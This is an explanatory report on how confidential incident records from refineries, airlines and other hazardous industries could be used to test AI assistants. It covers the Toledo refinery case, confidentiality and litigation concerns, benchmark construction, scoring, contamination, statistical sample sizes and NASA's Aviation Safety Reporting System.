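# Sharing confidential incident data to evaluate AI in hazardous industries

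## What incident records contain and why companies keep them private

Airlines, nuclear plants, refineries and offshore operators keep detailed records of what goes wrong. Many of these companies are also adopting AI assistants, which answer questions or give advice to the people who run or maintain hazardous equipment. The records would make realistic tests for the assistants because they preserve what the warning signs looked like before anyone knew how the event would end. Companies rarely let outsiders see these records, and anyone who wants to build a test from them has to understand why.

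An incident is an unplanned event in an industrial operation that caused harm or could have. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. The incident record is everything kept about the event: reports, logs, sensor data and the findings on its cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines incidents and near misses in much the same way, but it covers harm that AI systems cause, such as a scam carried out with a chatbot's help. This report covers the use of industrial incidents, such as those in a refinery or on a runway, to test AI. Those incidents usually involved no AI.

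### A near miss at the Toledo refinery

On 13 November 2019 a cold front reached Toledo, Ohio, and a boiler tripped at the refinery BP ran nearby. The whole site lost steam, which crippled the only pump available to empty naphtha, a light flammable liquid, from a drum at the top of the crude distillation unit. As the level rose, operators opened a valve 80 to 100 percent to send the naphtha to another unit, the coker gas plant. Solid compounds called hydrates had plugged a line there in the cold, so the naphtha backed up through an open bypass into the fuel gas mix drum, a vessel that normally receives gas on its way to the furnaces and boilers.

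The two gauges measuring the level in that drum disagreed. A radar gauge showed 100 percent, while a pressure gauge, whose reading depends on the density of the liquid, rose to about 65 percent and stuck there. Operators drained the drum by hand into the flare system and the oily water sewer, changed the mix of crude oil to make less naphtha, and cut the flow through the valve, and no naphtha reached the ground.

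BP's investigators used a method called Five Whys, which means asking "why?" repeatedly until a root cause appears. They traced the naphtha's path, but both of their action items dealt with the hydrate plug. They proposed no lasting fix for the overflow or the conflicting gauges. A hazard review of the gas plant in February 2020 left out the incident because the drum was covered by a different unit's review. On 20 September 2022, naphtha flowed by the same route into the same drum. Two operators, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, released the liquid to the ground, and the vapour ignited and killed them.

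The public knows about the 2019 event because of the 2022 fire. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes the 2019 event in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The CSB is a federal agency that investigates chemical releases that kill, seriously injure or do substantial damage, and the 2019 event did none of these things. Without the deaths in 2022, it would probably have stayed in the refinery's files, as most near misses do. Yet much of the useful evidence is in near misses. Sepeda observes in *Lessons Learned from Process Incident Databases*, a paper for the chemical industry's process safety centre, that precursors almost always precede a major accident and that a system's first failure rarely causes a catastrophe.

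An evaluator, meaning whoever tests the assistant, could use the 2019 record to write test items, each a question with a way to score the answer. (An evaluator is independent if it is neither the assistant's developer nor its customer.) One item could give the two level readings, the valve positions and the state of the steam supply, then ask how full the drum is and where the liquid is coming from. A second could give the investigators' chain of causes and ask what the action list lacks. Investigators' mistakes are useful for writing items like the second, but they can also mislead the evaluator. An evaluator who took BP's 2019 conclusion as the correct answer would mark down an assistant that spotted the real problem.

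Evaluators need the raw data from an incident as much as the narrative. On the day of the fire, the control console logged 3,712 alarms in about twelve hours. The usual threshold for an "alarm flood" is ten in ten minutes. During the last 75 minutes, the most frequent alarm signalled high flow from the gas plant to the mix drum, which pointed towards the source of the liquid. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. To test whether an assistant could have picked out that alarm, an evaluator needs the full log, because the published report condenses it into charts, counts and a ranking of the most frequent alarms. Real data also has gaps that an invented scenario would probably leave out. In August 2021, the radar gauge stopped sending readings to the refinery's data archive, although the control room could still see them. An assistant connected only to the archive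 would therefore have lacked readings from the gauge that read 100 percent in 2019.

Incident records also include recoveries, while accident reports are mostly about days when the response failed. An assistant tested only on accident reports could score well by always advising a shutdown. The 2019 record describes how people worked out a way to recover from a bad situation, so an evaluator could use it to check whether the assistant recognises a way to recover.

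The Toledo incident is now a poor choice for such a test because the CSB's report has been public since June 2024. A model may have trained on the report, and this contamination can inflate its score. The best test items come from similar incidents whose records have never been published.

### What companies are afraid of

Commercial confidentiality is a company's interest in keeping records from rivals, customers, litigants and regulators. Each poses a different risk to the company, so a safeguard against one may not protect it from another. The Society of Petroleum Engineers and the US offshore regulator held a summit on sharing safety data in April 2016. The obstacles discussed there included confidentiality, legal discovery and government regulation, according to JPT's *Assessing the Processes, Tools, and Value of Sharing and Learning* (2016).

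Lawsuits offer the clearest example of how a promise of secrecy from one holder of a record does not protect copies held by others. Comair Flight 5191 crashed on 27 August 2006 after its crew tried to take off from a runway in Lexington, Kentucky, that was too short, and 49 people died. Lawyers for the families asked for reports that Comair's employees had filed under the Aviation Safety Action Program, a voluntary scheme of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Comair fought the request, lost before a magistrate judge and then a district judge, and handed the reports over, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2008). The law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), reports that the court considered its ruling consistent with earlier decisions, which held that federal rules restricted disclosure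 by the FAA but gave the airline no privilege of its own.

The same case also raised the fear that individual workers would be blamed. Southwest Airlines' lawyers told the court that if staff knew a report could pull them into civil litigation, "they will be much less likely to report potential safety problems" (Claims Journal, 2008). This was a prediction by an airline with its own reasons to want the reports kept private, and Comair said it would stay in the programme despite the ruling. Still, the fear is plausible, because a record can identify a worker without naming them. At about 4 a.m. on the day of the Toledo fire, a shift supervisor wrote in the incident database that pressure in one system "was allowed to get up" close to the point where a relief valve opens. One person normally staffed that control console, so colleagues would know who was meant.

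Companies worry about enforcement because the body that collects incident reports to learn from them may also be able to punish the companies involved. Wei and Heim argue that a voluntary scheme run by a regulator would fail if the prospect of fines deterred people from reporting. The US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), tried to remove that prospect when it launched SafeOCS, a voluntary system for reporting near misses. In Drilling Contractor's *BSEE op-ed*, the agency promised that it would see only aggregated trends and would have no access to reporters' identities.

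Fear of prosecutors also affects what companies write down. According to the trade news site Energy Voice, a confidential investigation report has traditionally been protected from disclosure if the company reasonably expected litigation and prepared the report mainly for that purpose. Lawyers therefore have most reason to keep the finding on cause confidential, but an evaluator needs that finding to score answers. Showing it to an outside tester could put the protection at risk.

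Companies also keep incident records private to protect trade secrets. A record like Toledo's shows how a plant connects its units, which crude it was running and how it responds when equipment fails. Some of the secrets belong to vendors, whose drawings and specifications operators hold under non-disclosure agreements. In OE Digital's *BSEE: Database for offshore drilling needed*, BSEE's director, Brian Salerno, named proprietary information as an obstacle to a shared offshore database and said he did not want regulators to mandate one.

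Concern for reputation can lead a company to keep incident records private even where the law is on its side. Sepeda notes that after a major incident a firm's share price can sink and its neighbours can withdraw their consent for it to operate. During a CSB investigation of its plant at Institute, West Virginia, Bayer CropScience labelled documents as security-sensitive under a maritime security law. Its chief executive, William Buckner, acknowledged in 2009 that the motives included limiting bad publicity and avoiding public pressure to store less methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical.

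The last and least obvious fear concerns competition law. Rivals who exchange commercial information can break the law even if nobody meant to fix a price. OEUK's *Competition Law Compliance Policy* (2022), from the British offshore trade body, warns members of serious consequences for companies and for directors personally. Joint safety work is still normal, and the OGA's *Competition & Collaboration* (2016), guidance from the UK's oil and gas regulator, treats the industry's safety initiative Step Change in Safety as an example of customary collaboration. But incident data can reveal commercial information along with the safety lesson. If rivals learn that a refinery has lost steam, they also learn that its output is about to fall. The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP) published a 28-page guide, *Data Sharing Guidance* (2021), for company lawyers who decide whether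 safety incident data may go to other companies.

Sepeda thought companies' reluctance to be named was valid in some cases and a holdover from an older way of thinking in others. An outside evaluator cannot easily tell these cases apart, and a company's lawyers have little to gain from risking disclosure.

The usual remedy is to have a custodian hold the records and decide who may use them, and to de-identify the records by removing details that would show which person, site or company each one concerns. IOGP has collected incident data from its members since 1985 and removes individual, company and other identifying references before publishing anything, according to its *Safety data reporting user guide*. This works well for annual statistics, the main purpose of the collection. But a test item needs much more detail than a statistic, and in a small industry that detail may identify the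 site even when no names are given.

### Two secrets

Even if a refinery overcame all of these fears and agreed to a test, the evaluator would face a second confidentiality problem. Developers of the strongest AI models generally keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private. They offer the model as a hosted service, where customers send text to computers the developer controls and get answers back. Testing a hosted model on an incident record therefore discloses the record to the developer. A litigant might then request the record from the developer as well as the refinery, and the same test items may be less useful next time because the developer has seen them.

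The refinery is reluctant to send its records to the developer, and the developer is reluctant to send its model to the refinery. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) advises nuclear companies to learn AI providers' data policies, to be careful what they put in prompts, and in some cases to use a private, dedicated environment for proprietary data. These steps reduce the exposure, though the company may still be relying on the provider's word. If a model's weights can be downloaded, the refinery can run it on its own machines, and the developer has no model to keep secret. But the result then applies only to that model, and the assistant the refinery means to buy may run on a different one. Secure enclaves, a kind of hardware-protected computing, are an attempt to keep both the records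 and the model private.

### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

Neutral reporting bodies, industry databases, regulators' datasets and the newer technical schemes each protect only some of these interests. Six questions can be used to compare them.

1. How realistic are the records? The IAEA prefers data from operating plants for testing, accepts laboratory data with a justification, and considers artificial data a poor basis. De-identification can cost realism too. Take the piping layout out of the Toledo record and nobody, human or AI, could work out where the naphtha came from.

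2. How many companies take part? The IAEA thinks it unlikely that any single plant has enough relevant data for some applications. One company's incidents also reflect that company's equipment and habits, so an assistant could pass its test and fail next door.

3. Who can see the records? The answer has to cover regulators, litigants, rivals, the press, the workers' own managers and the AI developer, because each of them corresponds to a different fear.

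4. How independent is the evaluator? A developer that tests its own product has an interest in the score, and so does a customer that has already bought it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends oversight by a publicly funded, independent body that regularly publishes its results, much as governments publish crash-test data for cars.

5. Can the test be repeated? Comparing this year's assistant with last year's requires the same items, or items of equal difficulty. Keeping the items the same for long invites developers to build for them, which is why the National Academies would have experts regularly update and randomise the scenarios. An arrangement therefore needs a steady supply of new records, and a single donation will run out.

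6. What does it cost to run, and who pays? Someone has to clean the records, check the findings on cause, write and score the items, and get each release past the lawyers. These costs recur every year, while the benefit is spread over a whole industry, including companies that contributed nothing.

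## Turning an incident record into a test for an AI assistant

Investigators write an incident record to explain an event. A test item should show the assistant only what was known before that explanation, so the evaluator must remove material from the record as well as write a question about it. The evaluator chooses the incidents, cuts each record at the moment of a decision, removes later conclusions, writes the task, sets a reference answer, and scores the assistant's answer. Researchers have tried most of these steps on public reports, with mixed results.

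### Choosing the incidents

The evaluator should fix a rule for choosing incidents before reading any of them. For a refinery, the rule might be every event in the past five years in which the level in a vessel left its normal range, or a random sample of those events if there are too many. Without a rule, people tend to pick dramatic cases, and would probably have passed over the 2019 near miss at Toledo, which hurt nobody. A company choosing its own cases also has a reason to leave out embarrassing ones.

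A test built from incident records can cover only what the records contain. Narratives like those that pilots send to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System are useful material, but they cover only the events that somebody chose to report. Quality filters narrow the set further. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 public reports of cloud-computing failures at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. It excludes reports with no useful account of the cause or the fix, and leaves out three other companies because most of their reports gave too little detail. An evaluator needs that detail to score answers, but the filtered set over-represents failures that engineers managed to explain. In a refinery, the unexplained events may be the ones where operators most need help. The evaluator should at least publish how many incidents the filters removed.

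The set also needs stretches of normal operation with a drifting gauge or a nuisance alarm, so that the evaluator can count false alarms too. If every item comes from an incident, an assistant can do well by treating every odd reading as an emergency.

### Cutting the record

The evaluator next picks a decision and keeps only the information people had when they made it. For Toledo in 2019, a natural point is the moment when the two level gauges disagreed. The test item would include the plant readings, alarm log and operating procedures. It would leave out the Five Whys analysis and, if nobody had found it yet, the hydrate plug.

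Timestamps need care, because a log entry about ten in the morning may have been written at the end of the shift, when its writer already knew how things turned out. Titles also give away answers. An assistant that sees a file called "overfill of fuel gas mix drum" learns about an overfill that the gauges could not show.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed rules for removing conclusions. Its benchmark measures whether a model can propose good hypotheses from uninterpreted evidence. Of its 988 cases, 103 come from reports by the CSB and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. An AI agent drafts each case from the finished report, and a second agent checks the draft and returns it with comments until it passes or reaches the limit on attempts. The case must keep the timeline, instrument readings,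 operators' actions, maintenance history and state of the alarms. It must leave out the agency's probable cause, conclusions and recommendations, along with any judgement about what "caused" or "contributed to" the event. The second agent also rejects a case that reads like a summary or has too little detail to support a real hypothesis.

Under these rules, the cases include what an investigator would know, such as the condition of a broken part and other evidence from after the event. That suits a test of an assistant for investigators or maintenance planners. A control-room assistant would have none of this later evidence, so its test needs an earlier cutoff for information.

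A test case can still contain hindsight when causal words are banned. The drafting agent reads the whole report and is instructed to preserve signals that people failed to act on, so it can pick out the signals that mattered. A case about the 2022 Toledo fire that mentioned only the alarm for high flow into the mix drum, out of the thousands of alarms that day, would give the answer away without using the word "caused". The evaluator can avoid this by supplying the full log or a mechanically chosen excerpt, such as every alarm in the previous hour.

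Nobody has published a measure of how often the safety cases leak the answer. Experts audited 60 of the benchmark's cases and passed 92 percent, but all 60 came from biomedicine, finance and social science.

Evaluators can also cut too much from an incident record. For CloudIR-Bench, two annotators independently marked the sentences that revealed a cause or a fix, and the team removed those sentences. The models then received only the title and a shortened summary. For one Gmail failure, the summary was a single sentence about email arriving late around the world, and the recorded cause was a configuration change that affected how Gmail manages traffic. Even a very good engineer probably could not infer that cause from the summary. Evaluators can check for this problem by giving the cut record to a few experienced operators. If none of them can make progress, a correct answer would be luck,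 and the evaluator should restore some evidence or ask the assistant which reading it would check next.

### Writing the task

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they include a short list of answers with the right one in it, and the operators at Toledo had no such list.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, has measured how much question format affects scores. Ninety-four experts wrote and reviewed questions on 35 power-sector topics, and EPRI tested leading models on the questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. According to EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025), the best models scored 83 to 86 percent on multiple choice. When the questions were open-ended, accuracy fell by about 27 points on average, and the top models scored only 46 to 71 percent on expert-level items.

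A utility that tests AI models only with multiple-choice questions can miss differences in how well they answer open-ended ones. Slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) give scores for four models, with harder questions counting for more. With web search, all four scored 88 percent on multiple-choice questions, but on open-ended questions GPT-5 scored 67, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64, Claude Sonnet 4.5 63 and Grok 4 52.

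Guessing explains little of the drop in scores from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. With four options per question, a model that knew 84 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 88 percent, only about four points more. Recognising a right answer is probably much easier than producing one. Some of the drop may also come from the grading. EPRI scores answers automatically, with optional expert review for higher-stakes questions, according to the EPRI Journal, and an automatic grader can mark down a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. The models date from 2025 and newer ones would probably score higher, but the gap is a good reason to make incident questions open-ended.

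EPRI's questions also differ from incident items in that they test published knowledge. The experts drew on publicly available sources, including EPRI's own reports, according to the American Public Power Association. A model that knows a great deal about transformers can still misread a confusing set of readings from one, and an incident item can test for that.

### Setting the reference answer

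The obvious reference answer is the investigators' finding, but investigators can miss the real problem, as BP's did at Toledo in 2019.

Findings can also be incomplete on purpose. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the causes they recorded reflect what engineers chose to document under operational and disclosure constraints. Their annotators also found some companies' reports harder to interpret than others. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.89 to 0.91 for summaries, causes and fixes at Azure and the two Google services, but 0.63 to 0.64 at GitHub and Atlassian. Confidential records could be better than public ones because a company has less reason to soften a finding that outsiders will never read, though its lawyers may have softened it anyway.

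A correct finding may be only one of several good answers. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for aircraft maintenance, includes 50 real troubleshooting cases on Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 aircraft, which the team turned into fault trees. A fault tree branches from a symptom through possible causes to the root cause. The team notes that the recorded diagnostic path is often not the only valid one. But their human graders award 0, 1 or 2 points for how well an answer matches the recorded tree, so a sound alternative can lose marks. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by treating their reference hypotheses as one entry among many, so a judge can prefer a model's hypotheses.

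Hindsight distorts judgements about actions even more than judgements about causes, because a risky step that happened to work looks like good practice in the record. In 2019, the Toledo crew drained naphtha by hand into the oily water sewer, and nothing caught fire. That outcome doesn't show that an assistant should recommend draining it that way, which is a question for process-safety engineers.

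A better method is to ask several experienced people to answer the item from the cut record before they learn how the event ended. They can list the actions they would accept, the actions they consider dangerous, and the information they would ask for first. The evaluator then compares their lists with the investigators' finding and asks them to resolve the differences. If the experts remain split, answers to that item should not be scored as simply right or wrong, though the evaluator can still use it to catch answers that all of them consider dangerous. This takes several hours of scarce experts' time per incident, which is probably why the public benchmarks have not done it.

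### Scoring the answers

Scoring a model's diagnosis by how closely its text resembles the recorded one works badly. Tran and colleagues tested eight models this way, using several standard measures. On BERTScore, which is designed to capture meaning as well as wording, every model's first-choice answers averaged between about 77 and 82 out of 100 at every company. When the team graded 375 diagnoses from three of the models by hand, they found 26 percent correct, and only seven matched the recorded cause precisely.

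In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests, and the model's answer attributed this to a problem with the "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was that engineers had changed the configuration of a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. The answer still scored well because it described the symptoms in much the same words as the reference. The models in this study are well behind today's best, so the 26 percent is dated, but the scoring method still has this weakness.

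The hand grading counted sixteen diagnoses as errors because the model declined to name a cause, which is a flaw for anyone who wants to copy the method in a control room. When the evidence is thin, the best answer can be to decline and name the instrument reading that would settle the question, and the scoring rules need to reward that.

Another option is to have an AI model act as judge. Zhong and colleagues found that their judge scored almost everything above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and that head-to-head comparisons separated the models much better. The team had the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, and combined the results into a ranking. A second judge model agreed with the first on only about 66 percent of individual safety comparisons, but the two rankings were very similar (correlation 0.94). Human experts also agreed closely with the judge overall, though nobody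 compared them on the safety cases.

A ranking helps a refinery choose between assistants but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough to use. To find that out, the evaluator has to score answers against a fixed standard, such as the experts' lists of acceptable actions. The evaluator also has to count dangerous answers separately, because an assistant that gives excellent advice nine times and tells the operator to open the wrong valve the tenth time still averages 90 percent.

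### What a large test on accident reports found

*SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of these tests on industrial accidents. The team collected more than 80,000 public reports from the CSB and two US agencies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. From the reports with informative figures, they produced 13,114 question-and-answer pairs, mostly multiple choice. Their software labels each piece of evidence as visible in the figure or found only in the text, so that questions do not present facts from the narrative as visible. A further 110,581 pairs come from labelled workplace photographs.

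On the 1,000-question test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.7 percent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 74.1 percent. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 37.4 percent. Zhu and colleagues then trained this model further on about 8,800 examples from their companion corpus. Training on the answers alone raised its score to 75.1 percent, and training on answers with written-out reasoning raised it to 89.0 percent.

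This is a substantial result for a company that wants to keep its records in-house, because a model of this size can run on a modest machine that the company owns. The model is also unlikely to have simply recalled the answers. The team removed training examples that shared a source document, question or image with the test, so the model had to apply what it learned from some accidents to others.

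The score is weak evidence of general skill at industrial safety. The small model beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only three questions in 1,000, which is well within chance. Some of its gain from training probably came from learning the format. Before training, it was right 52 percent of the time when the correct option was A, but only 32 to 34 percent of the time for the other letters, which suggests that it leaned towards A whatever the question.

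The same pipeline also wrote the training and test questions, so they share a style. To measure how much that can matter, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, trained the model Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, or on reworded versions of that half, and tested it on the other half. Scores on the unseen half rose by up to 22 points, while scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. The gain in SafeSceneReason was 52 points, so this effect may not explain all of it, but Zhu and colleagues did not test the trained model on anyone else's questions.

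The gain was also smallest on the questions an operator would care about most, those on choosing a safeguard or a course of action. Only 27 of the 1,000 questions are of this kind, and the small model got 19 of them right before training and 23 after. On questions about quantities, its score rose from 25 percent to 88. An evaluator with unpublished incidents could find out how much of the improvement is real by giving both versions of the model the same open-ended questions about them, written by people who had no part in the training corpus.

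### Contamination

All of these tests use public reports, so the models may have trained on the answers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, measured how well 31 models could predict the text of well-known mathematics benchmarks. They found many signs that models had trained on benchmark material, including test questions.

To measure the effect on scores, researchers have to contaminate a model deliberately. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text into which they had mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved. At around 100 copies the scores rose sharply, and at the highest doses they reached the ceiling. When the team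 reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared, which points to memorised text. (The uncontaminated models solved almost none of the problems, so they had little mathematical ability to build on.)

It is unclear how far this applies to commercial models, since the largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies of the test, but extra training on fresh text weakened the effect. *The Contamination Paradox* suggests this is because memorisation depends on a model's capacity and on how much memorising the test reduces its training error. It also cites earlier work that found little or no effect under the training conditions common for the most advanced models.

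For accident reports, paraphrases in the training data are probably a bigger worry than exact copies. Few CSB reports appear a hundred times word for word on the web, but journalists, lawyers, consultants and trainers constantly retell the famous accidents, usually including the cause. A model that has read many accounts of the Deepwater Horizon blowout can recall the cause instead of diagnosing it. Filters that look for matching strings of words miss these retellings. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 for passages equivalent in content to benchmark questions. They found at least one for every problem in one programming benchmark and for 76 percent of the problems in another.

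Evaluators who must use public incidents can limit how much the AI's memory of them distorts the results. Zhong and colleagues used only safety reports released in 2025 or later, though that protection fades as developers train on newer text, and news stories about an incident often appear before the report. An evaluator can also change names, quantities and layout, then compare the score with the score on the original. A large drop suggests that the AI remembered the original. The changes must be physically consistent, however, because a new liquid density would also change the reading on a pressure-based level gauge.

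Unpublished incidents address the problem more directly because a model cannot have trained on a record that never left the company. It may have trained on accounts of similar incidents, but good engineers have read about those too, and the assistant is meant to apply that knowledge to new cases. However, outsiders cannot inspect the test items. Tran and colleagues built a public benchmark because earlier research on cloud incidents relied on private company data that nobody else could use to check the results. An independent evaluator can partly make up for this lack of openness.

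### How a private test wears out

Private test questions lose value with use, partly because the developer of a hosted model sees the questions it is tested on. Scores also leak information, even if the developer never reads a question, because a developer that can test many versions of a model can keep the one that happens to score best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. The study found that letting developers choose which results to publish biased the ranking in their favour. Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released its Llama 4 models.

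The bias can be large when the test is small. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of an assistant, each of which would answer exactly 80 percent of all possible incidents correctly. On a test of 50 incidents, chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points, and the best of the 27 would score about 90 percent on average. On 500 incidents, the standard deviation falls to 1.8 points and the best version would score between 83 and 84 percent. The real inflation would be smaller because versions of one assistant tend to fail on the same items, but a developer could still easily get a misleadingly high score on a small private test by trying many versions.

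The evaluator can limit the number of attempts, publish every result and give developers only a total score, so that they cannot tell which items they failed. The most reliable score comes from incidents kept secret and used only once, on the final version of the assistant. The evaluator should not use these incidents again. Publishing them afterwards, where the company allows it, would let outsiders judge how good the test was.

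### How many incidents a test needs

An assistant that gets 40 of 50 incidents right scores 80 percent, but its true success rate on incidents of that kind could be quite different. A 95 percent interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a score p on n incidents, one common version, the Wilson interval, is centred at (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n) and extends z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) on either side, where z is 1.96. For 40 out of 50, the centre is 77.9 percent and the interval extends 10.9 points each way, from about 67 to 89 percent.

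Dangerous answers need a different calculation, because the evaluator hopes to see none. If an assistant gave a dangerous answer in 1 percent of cases, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Seeing none in 300 cases therefore makes a rate above about 1 percent unlikely, but does not rule out lower rates. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of cases.

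| Incidents tested | 95% interval if the assistant scores 80% | Likely upper limit on dangerous answers if the test finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 6% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3% |
| 300 | 75% to 84% | 1% |
| 500 | 76% to 83% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 79% to 81% | 0.1% |

A 1 percent rate of dangerous answers is not reassuring in a busy control room. If operators asked 100 such questions a day, they would get about one dangerous answer a day.

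The number of separate incidents matters most. EPRI ran each model three times, which shows how much its answers vary from run to run, but repeat runs don't add incidents. Writing ten questions about each incident helps only a little more. If the results of questions on the same incident have a correlation of 0.5, then 500 questions from 50 incidents carry about as much information as 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 91, independent questions. The 50 fault trees in the aircraft-maintenance benchmark and the 103 safety cases from Zhong and colleagues are therefore small samples, however many questions each one yields.

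Comparing two assistants takes more incidents than most people expect. If each were tested on a different set of 500, scores of 80 and 84 percent would still be compatible with no real difference between them. Testing both on the same incidents helps, because the evaluator can look only at those where their results differ.

These figures assume that the incidents are a fair sample of those the assistant will handle, and one refinery's records may not be. A single site may also take decades to collect 300 comparable serious incidents, so a test that can rule out even a 1 percent rate of dangerous answers will usually need records, or at least scores, from several companies.

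## Reporting to a neutral body: NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been sending accounts of their own mistakes to an outside body, NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA, which regulates aviation and punishes violations, pays for most of the system. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it has received more than 2.3 million reports. NASA removes the names and publishes some of the reports, so they are an easy source of real incidents for testing an AI assistant, though each contains much less detail than a company's own record.

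### Why the FAA handed the job to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. Linda Connell, who directed the ASRS until 2018, says in *Safety through confidentiality*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that United also told the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information".

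The FAA started its own reporting programme on 30 April 1975. AOPA's article says that it received no reports in six months, which is probably an exaggeration. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the FAA ran the programme "without result", but also that the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which is impossible if it started at zero. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in NASA's first three months, and a tenth of that is about 150. The six-month figure also looks doubtful because, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, the agency signed its agreement with NASA on 15 August 1975, only three and a half months after the programme began. The FAA probably received a small number of reports and gave up running the programme itself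 well before six months had passed.

Pilots had reasons to distrust the FAA. It had run a scheme for reporting near collisions from 1968 to 1971, but withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so far that the agency abandoned the scheme. Eisenbraun reports that many in aviation also believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted data.

The 1975 programme already offered to waive penalties, so immunity alone cannot explain why reports increased under NASA. Moving the reports to NASA probably mattered more, because NASA had no power to punish anyone. The FAA also had to agree to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database before pilots' and controllers' organisations would recommend the system to their members. NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976, and more than 99 percent of the relevant reports in the first three months included the reporter's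 name.

### What happens to a report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes flying through a corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and he thought he had permission to enter. Nothing dramatic happened, and he reported the incident to NASA.

Reporters fill in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top has spaces for their name, address and telephone number. Below it are boxes for details such as the weather and the type of aircraft, and a space to describe what happened. Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which covers the system up to the end of 2023. The staff includes experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports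 of accidents to the NTSB, with the reporter's name still attached.

The analysts group reports about the same event, such as a captain's and a controller's. They may also call a reporter to clarify a report. In 1979, according to Eisenbraun, they needed to call about 16 percent of reporters and reached about 70 percent of those they tried.

The analysts then remove names, companies and anything else that could identify the reporter. They make dates less precise and may list an airport as "ZZZ". NASA sends the identifying strip back to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It destroys the original report after processing, and can then no longer contact the reporter with further questions.

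Analysts code the selected reports using standard categories. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written when he directed the ASRS, Reynard explains that these include "recovery" factors, the reasons an incident did not become an accident. A second analyst checks the coding before the report enters the public database. According to AOPA, about 7 percent of reports reach the database. Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, lists five kinds of event that analysts always code in full, including near midair collisions and loss of control.

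If a report reveals a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an alert without waiting for the report to enter the database. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts. In 2023, one alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the agency set a date for correcting them.

### What the reporter gets

The FAA gives reporters two kinds of protection. Under a federal regulation, it may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, for example from a controller, it can still investigate and record the violation. But under its current policy, Advisory Circular 00-46F, it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if they meet four conditions:

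- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to fly or do their job.
- The FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

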